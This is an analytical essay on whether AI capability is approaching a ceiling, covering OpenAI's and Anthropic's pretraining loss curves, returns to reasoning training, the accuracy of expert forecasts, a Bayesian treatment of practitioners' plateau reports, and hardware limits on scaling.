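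Alexander's rule estimates when a trend will change shape, which can mean speeding up, as the time horizon did around 2024. Some of the 22 per cent therefore covers faster progress rather than a plateau. People also tend to ask about a plateau after a disappointing model or a long run of successes, rather than at random moments, and either might carry information that the rule leaves out.

Alexander intends the rule for cases of near-total ignorance, and says that a forecaster who understands the process should use that knowledge instead. For example, suppose an infection reaches a village of 1,000 people, and the number who have caught it doubles every three days, rising to 512 after 27 days. Lindy's law gives a 10 per cent chance that this growth will end within the next three days. But only 488 people remain uninfected, so the number cannot double again.

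His other evidence is a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon, with Ge and colleagues' paper first. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected year after year that solar power would stop growing. These cases show that forecasters can be wrong about the timing many times in a row, but he picked them because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

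AI forecasters know some of the causes of growth. The LessWrong post that put growth at ten times a year predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of spending on computing. A developer that uses 5 per cent of its computing for reasoning training can increase that amount twentyfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses 50 per cent can only double it. After that, reasoning training can grow no faster than total computing. A forecaster who knew the current share could estimate when this source of growth would run out, without fitting a curve to the models' scores.

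## The pretraining slowdown of 2023 to 2025 and what followed

From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, and many people took this as a sign AI was approaching a limit. In November 2026 the company published its pretraining loss for those years and the months that followed. This episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether diminishing returns predict a ceiling, because the stall, the conclusions people drew from it and its end are all on record.

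### Reports from inside the companies

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

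OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was very expensive to run. Within two months the company announced that it would withdraw the model from developers in favour of GPT-4.1, which cost far less and did as well or better on many tasks.

The conclusions people drew from this varied widely in scope. Sutskever's remark was about one stage of training. Andreessen spoke of a ceiling on the capabilities of current models, and Marcus declared that pure scaling had failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall.

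Journalists rarely reported whether the loss had fallen less than the scaling laws predicted, or had fallen as predicted without making the models much more useful.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki released the figures to help developers agree on shared safety limits, although the figures would also show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. They cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news lists most of the values below, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the one for GPT-4o and o1. The last column converts each loss to perplexity.

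| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (September 2024) | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (2026) | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by no more than about 0.01 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and stayed nearly flat for a long time afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So the reported slowdown was real, at least at OpenAI.

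GPT-4.5 was an exception. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So the large run that disappointed people in 2024 had lowered the loss, and people were disappointed by how much the lower loss was worth. The GPT-4.5 team held that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models. The changes were evidently not large enough to justify the price.

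The flat stretch is also weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it looks, because OpenAI was not simply adding compute to each new model. It launched GPT-4o at half the price of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. If the lower price reflected a lower cost, OpenAI was getting the same loss for less money, and a chart of loss against time doesn't show that progress.

Public research on pretraining also continued. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open training recipe and one public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable when the training data differ. Over the six years, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10^19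 operations, about a millionth of what a leading model uses, so these figures may not hold at that scale. The figures also do not separate the slowdown from the years before it.

Then the loss began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, with the loss falling by 0.022 a year before that point and 0.156 a year after it. Getting from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would have taken six and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes 11 months at the later one. METR now estimates that the later rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

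### Capability gains at a constant loss

General capability plateaued briefly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. By February 2024, the index had gone almost a year without a better model, and judging by OpenAI's pretraining loss, the plateau would have seemed to continue for almost two more years.

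The two measures then diverged. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. The Rupture Brief attributes the GPT-4o and o1 scores to an internal Anthropic index. Epoch AI's own scale gives similar values. On that scale, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier, while the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is 16 points.

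Because the losses match, better pretraining can't explain much of the gap. Most of the gap came from reasoning training and letting the models work longer before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that written-out reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so OpenAI's loss curve could not have shown the most important advance of the period.

This is a clear counterexample to premise 3, which requires the stalled measure to track ability. It less clearly refutes the people who had said that progress had hit a wall. Marcus had said that the field would probably need new ideas as well as scale, and reasoning training at this scale was arguably one. But this training did not need a new kind of network or a new principle of learning, and it was already available when concern about a slowdown peaked, since OpenAI had released o1 two months before the reports about Orion.

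### How steeply the cost of reasoning training rises

Reasoning training may only have postponed the limit if it also has diminishing returns. Ord made this argument in October 2025, based on the charts OpenAI published with o1. On a school mathematics competition, giving the model about 100 times as much computing when it answered raised its accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Giving it 100 times as much reasoning training raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The trend for training is about half as steep, so a 60-point gain would take around 10,000 times as much reasoning training.

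He then converted this into model generations. Each GPT generation had used very roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers estimate that matching one such step through longer thinking alone takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases as longer thinking does, matching one generation takes a million times (1,000 × 1,000) as much training compute.

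Early gains still took little compute, because developers started with almost none and could multiply the amount many times over. By the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, reasoning training was using nearly as much compute as pretraining. Another millionfold increase from there is not feasible. Ord therefore thinks much of the remaining gain has to come from longer reasoning at inference.

The estimate comes from one model's results on one competition, and percentage scores are a poor scale for measuring steepness. It also describes a case where the base model and training method stay fixed. A better base model or a better choice of problems could give a higher score for the same reasoning budget, as better recipes did in pretraining. Ord could reply, as he does for pretraining, that such improvements shift the curve without flattening it.

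Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that most recent gains come from unsustainable increases in how long models think. One reader suggested comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the models' time horizon doubles. If both double every four months, automating an hour of human work costs the same as before. If the cost doubles every two months while the horizon still doubles every four, the cost per hour of work doubles every four months and eventually exceeds a person's wage. Only the second pattern would mean that progress is using up a limited cost advantage over human workers.

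METR researchers have since suggested in a preliminary note that models differ in how well they use additional output, as well as in how much they produce. A model that wastes fewer steps could gain from longer thinking without costing more. If this hypothesis holds, longer thinking is partly a skill that developers can improve.

Ord's figures are a good reason to doubt that reasoning training can keep adding capability at its early pace through more computing power alone, but they do not show a level at which the gains would stop.

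### Anthropic's curve

OpenAI's figures cover one company, and its stall might have reflected a limit that every developer had reached. Anthropic's loss curve provides a comparison. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The levels of the two curves are not comparable, because Anthropic measures loss on its own code, but their shapes are informative.

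Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no comparable flat period beforehand. The two companies used much the same method in the same years, but only OpenAI stalled. An OpenAI researcher's accurate report of the stall could therefore have described a problem specific to OpenAI.

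The companies' capability scores sped up at different times too. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that the doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 reflected a doubling at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of similar size in late 2025.

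| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss before 2026 | nearly flat after GPT-4 | kept falling |
| Pretraining loss in 2026 | falling four to ten times faster | apparently falling faster |
| Capability index speeds up | mid to late 2024 | late 2025 |

People credit the first speed-up to reasoning training and the second to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist argued that the two look alike and may have the same cause. If both came from reasoning training, which reached Anthropic at full scale a year later, each company has had one acceleration and there is no reason to expect a series of them. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled would then be right, but its guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration would be wrong.

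The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist says, and the timing is not a perfect fit. Anthropic had been selling a model with reasoning training since February 2025, so the explanation requires the large-scale version to have arrived some months later. METR also saw internal evidence that outsiders cannot see. But the deflationary explanation does little to support a ceiling. Davidson notes that if progress sped up and AI did not supply the extra labour, the same effort must have produced more progress. That is the opposite of diminishing returns, at least while the new method offered easy gains.

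### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Reasoning training hardly affects loss, so none of this explains why OpenAI's loss suddenly improved in 2026. One possible explanation is that AI helped with the research. Coding agents had become much more capable by then, and the evidence from Anthropic makes a large effect plausible. But Pachocki places the most dramatic effect in the future, writing that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

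The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the public record already explains most of the jump. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to where METR's two lines meet. On this account, OpenAI fixed whatever had spoiled its large runs, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then used chips it had previously been unable to use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. The commenter does not claim certainty, but calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and thinks METR should have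 included it.

A rough calculation supports gw. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much computing, or the same computing used 37 times as efficiently. If the model at 0.76 is the one behind OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow, as gw supposes, that improvement took three and a half years, or a factor of 2.8 a year. By the estimates Ord uses, better algorithms alone supply about a factor of 3 a year, before counting any growth in chips. The law was fitted to different text, and a less favourable exponent of 0.03 would raise the annual factor to about 5.6, but algorithms and additional chips together would normally provide that too. The total improvement since GPT-4 is therefore unremarkable, and a backlog would explain why so much of it arrived in a few months.

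More computing is part of gw's explanation but is unlikely to be all of it. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws predict slower improvement in loss. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations. His account covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI may have relied more on size.

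The curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that Ord has this worry, and mentions two reasons for caution. The first is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and GPT-4o used another, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 and the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, so the average loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of about 0.95. A real improvement of 5 per cent would then look like no improvement.

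The tokenizer change could explain some of the flatness between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not a faster fall in 2026, two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Reporting loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

The second reason is that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out code. All the models were tested on the same sample, so an unrepresentative one would affect all their results. Newer training data may also contain more code that resembles the sample, which would lower the loss on it without making the model better at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and two facts support him. Anthropic's loss, measured on other code, also seems to have fallen faster this year, and OpenAI's models began to solve famous problems in mathematics at about the time their loss dropped.

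However, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a change of pace in early 2026. If pretraining had improved so much faster, one might expect general capability to speed up as well. METR tried to explain this discrepancy in its note on how well models use additional output. OpenAI's models may have drawn most of their gains from reasoning in one period and from pretraining in the next. As an invented example, suppose reasoning added 12 points to the index in one year and pretraining added 2, and the next year reasoning added 5 and pretraining 9. The index would rise by 14 points both years, showing neither the slowdown in gains from reasoning nor the acceleration in gains from pretraining.

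This would fit both Ord's view that the returns to reasoning training are shrinking and the steady rise in the index. It is only a possibility, since nobody outside the companies can separate the two contributions for the newest models.

The next year or so of data should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, even though research continues as before. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. A slowdown in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of a ceiling, because gw's backlog explanation also predicts a slowdown.

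### The episode as a test of the inference

In December 2025, an OpenAI employee who knew only the company's pretraining losses would have seen very little progress for almost three years, and could have concluded that general capability was near a ceiling. That conclusion would have been wrong, because general capability had already risen a long way through improvements that pretraining loss doesn't measure, and because the loss itself then fell more within a year than it had since GPT-3.5.

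The narrower claims were correct. OpenAI was getting little from pretraining, and the next large gain did come from somewhere else. Neither the loss nor the index tests Sutskever's forecast that current methods will keep improving but never learn as people do.

The episode may not generalise, because the stall ended under unusually favourable conditions that need not recur. OpenAI already had a second method, which it could expand many times over at little cost, and it had the money to keep repairing the first. If pretraining and reasoning training both stalled while using most of the available chips, developers would need a third source of gains, and the events of 2024 are not evidence that one exists.

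The recovery is also weak evidence of where the loss will end up. OpenAI's code, like any other text, has an irreducible loss, and nobody knows whether it is 0.7 or 0.3. If it is near 0.7, OpenAI's curve will flatten soon, however good its research is, and the company will need another measure to tell whether its models are still improving.

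## How much a practitioner's report of a plateau should count

Anyone at OpenAI who concluded from the company's flat pretraining loss that general capability had reached a ceiling would have been wrong, even though the loss figures were accurate. Premise 6, that practitioners are well placed to tell whether a limit is near, covers both the figures and the conclusion. The figures deserve more trust, because people who build AI systems observe their own results directly but have to guess at most of what decides the future of the field.

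### What first-hand work reveals

Practitioners know which changes failed. Researchers seldom publish ideas that did not work, so a team that has spent a year on a method may be the only source of this information. The team also knows how much staff time and how many chips each gain took, and it knows where a system fails because it reads individual failures as well as average scores. For example, OpenAI's engineers found that flawed problems explained much of the stall in SWE-bench Verified scores only by reviewing failures one at a time.

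Even a thorough record of failures supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a team tries 30 ideas for improving a method and none works. If one idea in ten worked, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so the team can be fairly sure that good ideas are rarer than that. If one in fifty worked, the chance would be 55 per cent, so the team's result would be unsurprising. A field that tried 1,000 ideas at that rate would still find about 20 that worked. The calculation applies only to ideas like the ones the team tried. In 2012, for example, object-detection specialists had not yet tried borrowing data from image classification.

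Practitioners see much less of other laboratories' unpublished work. METR's November estimate of the pace of progress inside Anthropic surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how it changed their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. The most bullish of them had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. After METR's estimate, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Whether or not they are right, they changed their forecasts because of evidence from inside one company, which engineers at rival companies could not see either.

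A team also learns little about funding from its own work. Chip engineers, for example, could not tell from their own results how many researchers the whole industry would hire.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known collection of practitioners' doubts is the survey that Russell helped organise. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran it for a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents. When respondents were asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

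The question is about what would happen if developers scaled up existing methods. A researcher who expected a new method to produce general intelligence within ten years could consistently answer "very unlikely". Many respondents did have another method in mind. In the survey's section on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that rule-based symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84 per cent thought neural networks alone would not be enough. These are opinions about which methods will work. The panel's chapter on robots and other embodied agents says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

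The wording also doesn't make clear what counts as a current approach. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning training had only just appeared in public. A respondent who considered it a new approach could fairly say that its later success did not contradict their answer.

The press reported a broader finding. RTInsights reported cautious optimism in the survey, while Live Science put "dead end" in its headline and described the question as being about scaling up large language models. Live Science also reported that some respondents cited levelling benchmark scores and the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI went on to release that August.

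Not all the respondents were practitioners in the sense premise 6 requires. About 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI itself notes that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, so most respondents had no first-hand experience of training one. They could also choose which topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI. If as few people answered the questions on general intelligence as those on embodied AI, the 76 per cent figure would be based on about 147 people. People also tend to choose topics they work on. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79 per cent called it relevant to their own research.

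The respondents may still be right. Their answer is reasonable evidence that many researchers in early 2025 thought the field needed something besides scale, a view Marcus and Sutskever share.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts let us check practitioners' judgement because they can turn out to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

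The first, fourth and fifth rows below come from Todd. The other two come from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecasters | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
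|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem? | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
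| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The researchers in the first row had all published at top conferences, and their median date was 28 years too late. Experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The top quartile put the chance at 81 per cent and the bottom quartile at 30 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to foresee the result, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

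Some of the misses are smaller than they look. The 33 per cent on the programming test is 5 problems out of 15. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one, so the new model added only two to the total. Todd forecast 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September. Epoch AI's corrections to the test account for part of that gap, but the best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, before the corrections.

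Todd attributes his own errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to the old trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The experts may still be doing this. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. When the survey opened, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that rate. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. The median forecast of 2030 therefore implies a marked slowdown.

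This record covers one short period of fast progress, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so the misses are not independent. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. Earlier forecasts were also more accurate than recent ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. They were too early on six and too late on six, and the only outcome outside their 90 per cent range was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* warns that some of the scoring was subjective, and that accuracy on near-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones.

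### Forecasts that were too fast

Two of the field's founders made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

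Simon and Newell were as close to the technology as anyone. They had built the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and they extrapolated from their own early success. A practitioner whose method has just stalled extrapolates in the same way, but towards slower progress.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that hospitals would not need new radiologists by 2021 and Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, which may partly explain why one in five sounds much worse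 than Todd's verdict on company leaders.

Experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive also change a lot. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which compares the two, adds that the results depend heavily on how the question is framed and that such surveys may attract optimists. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, though 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that this was two years later than the forecast a year before.

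A median that shifts by 13 years in one year reflects the latest models more than settled knowledge of where the field will end up. These surveys do show that the typical expert does not expect a ceiling below human level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happened. The remaining 20 per cent includes the chances of a ceiling, slow progress, high costs and disagreement among the panel.

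### What one report adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(ceiling | report) = P(report | ceiling) × P(ceiling) / P(report)

The left side is the probability of a ceiling after someone reports a plateau. P(ceiling) is the probability before the report, and P(report) is how often such reports occur, whether or not there is a ceiling.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 fields look like AI today and that general capability is close to a ceiling in 100 of them. Practitioners report a plateau in 90 per cent of the fields near a ceiling, which gives 90 reports. They also report one in 60 per cent of the other 900 fields, because returns on most methods shrink sooner or later, and that gives 540 reports. Of the 630 reports, 90 come from fields near a ceiling, so hearing a report should raise the probability of a ceiling only from 10 to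 14 per cent.

The important number is the 60 per cent chance that a practitioner would report a plateau even if there were no ceiling. If that chance were 30 per cent, the report would raise the probability of a ceiling to 25 per cent. If it were 90 per cent, the report would have no effect, however sincere and accurate the practitioner was.

With the original numbers, a report of no plateau is more informative than a report of a plateau. Practitioners report no plateau in 10 of the 100 fields with a ceiling and 360 of the 900 without one, so such a report lowers the probability of a ceiling from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent.

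Many weak reports can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Each report above multiplies the odds of a ceiling by 1.5, the ratio of 90 to 60. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to nearly 87 per cent. If all ten people had instead read about the same disappointing model, their reports would count as one, and the probability would be near 14 per cent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites both the modest results of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the AAAI survey as reasons to doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence. But journalists had been reporting on OpenAI's trouble with that model since November 2024, while AAAI's study was under way, so some respondents probably had it in mind, and giving both full weight would count part of the evidence twice.

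### Who gains from saying so

Company leaders have reasons to deny a plateau. Russell told Live Science that AI companies have taken so much money from investors that they "cannot afford to admit they made a mistake", and so can only double down. Employees who own shares have a similar interest. Leaders may also gain from dramatic warnings that make the technology sound powerful, though AAAI reasonably questions whether companies benefit from the idea that their products could end humanity.

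Sceptics have interests too. Marcus and Sutskever each propose an alternative to scaling, so concluding that scaling has reached its limit favours their own ideas. Academics who cannot afford to train leading models have reason to hope that something cheaper will matter more. According to AAAI, researchers also learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", in which the field lost credibility by over-promising. Such researchers may find it safer to underestimate progress than to repeat Simon's mistake.

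The same calculation can account for incentives, which affect how often people make a claim both when it is true and when it is false. Suppose the probability of a ceiling starts at 10 per cent, and company leaders announce that there is no wall in 95 per cent of fields without a ceiling and 85 per cent of fields with one. Their announcement lowers the probability only to 9 per cent. An admission that progress has stopped is stronger evidence because the speaker has so much to lose by making it. If leaders make that admission in 15 per cent of fields with a ceiling and 5 per cent of those without, it raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent.

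A reader should give less weight to claims from people with a stake in the answer, without assuming the opposite is true. Company leaders had the strongest incentive to exaggerate, but over the 18 months Todd considered, they were closer to the truth than most forecasters with no stake.

Confidentiality hides evidence both for and against a plateau. Employees often cannot publicly describe training runs, whether they failed or succeeded, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

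### Reports that would count for more

A report of a plateau is more informative when it would be unlikely without a ceiling. The table again uses invented numbers and starts from a probability of 10 per cent.

| Report | Chance of it with a ceiling | Chance of it without | Probability of a ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team's returns are shrinking on one method | 90% | 60% | 14% |
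| Several independent groups have stalled on the same method | 80% | 25% | 26% |
| Independent groups using different methods have stalled on many tasks | 70% | 7% | 53% |
| The same, while effort kept rising, with a cause that others have tested | 50% | 1% | 85% |

A report of a plateau should count for more when independent groups find the same thing, because one company can have a problem of its own, as OpenAI apparently did with pretraining. It should also count for more when the plateau appears across different methods and many tasks, since a single method may have a weakness that a successor could avoid, and a single test may be faulty. If effort was rising at the time, that rules out the simplest explanation for the stall, that budgets or chips stopped growing.

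When a practitioner gives a cause for a plateau, other researchers can check it. Minsky and Papert's proof specified which machines it covered, so other researchers could tell which designs it didn't apply to. A report that says only "We tried everything and it stopped working" gives them nothing specific to test. If a team says its model stalled for lack of labelled data, another team can add data and see whether progress resumes. An explanation that holds up in several such tests is much stronger evidence than the stall alone.

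The reports of late 2024 came from inside three companies, which makes them stronger evidence than reports from only one. But all three companies were scaling up pretraining, and nobody had tested a possible cause of the plateau. The reports therefore fit the second row, where the odds are still nearly three to one against a ceiling.

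## Arguments for a ceiling from hardware, data and the way models learn

Sceptics have proposed three testable causes for a ceiling: chips have stopped getting much better for the money, human-written text is running out, and models trained to predict text cannot keep learning as people do.

### The cost of moving data

Tim Dettmers made the hardware case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making large models cheaper to train and run. He complains that people discuss superintelligence and scaling laws as if they were philosophical thought experiments, and forget that "computation is physical" (reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025).

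A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. As engineers shrank transistors, arithmetic came to need very little energy. The energy needed to fetch a number fell less, because it grows with the distance the number travels. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the standard design that keeps memory and processor apart.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do nearly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units fully used, it needs to do about 300 operations on every byte it reads. When a model writes one token for one user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter and does two operations with it, or one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving hundreds of users at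 once reduces this idle time, since the chip can read each parameter once for all of them.

Dettmers claims that chips peaked in performance per unit of cost around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as arithmetic on shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 reduces the resources needed to move and multiply each number, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

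Dettmers combines this with the scaling laws, under which steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips also provide ten times as much computing per dollar at each step, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the fifth step costs 10,000 times as much as the first. He therefore expected one or two more years of scaling before further gains became physically infeasible.

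His argument is mainly about what developers can afford. It would put a ceiling on scaling at a given budget, but he doesn't specify which abilities lie beyond that ceiling. The forecast runs until December 2027, so it could still prove right.

### How much capacity the chips have left

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip programs at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often used only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and chips generating text often used less than 10 per cent. Fu also pointed out that released models lag behind the hardware. The models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and developers had yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 new ones.

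There is plenty of evidence that computing power is being wasted. Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* relays a report that xAI was getting about 11 per cent of the possible work from some 550,000 chips. In one of the tests listed beside SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, an AMD chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 110 times as much text after 26 days of software improvements. Much of that gain probably reflects how poor the initial software was.

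However, Fu's headroom can be used only once. Going from 20 per cent to 100 would multiply the useful computing by five, and nobody gets to 100. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put growth in pretraining computing at fourfold a year, so a factor of five equals about 14 months of growth. Some of the idle capacity also results from the problem Dettmers describes. Machine Heart attributes xAI's low figure to coordination, network and scheduling bottlenecks, and a chip waiting for data from another chip does no arithmetic. Fu's reply gives good reason to expect the hardware limit later than Dettmers did, but not to doubt that there is one.

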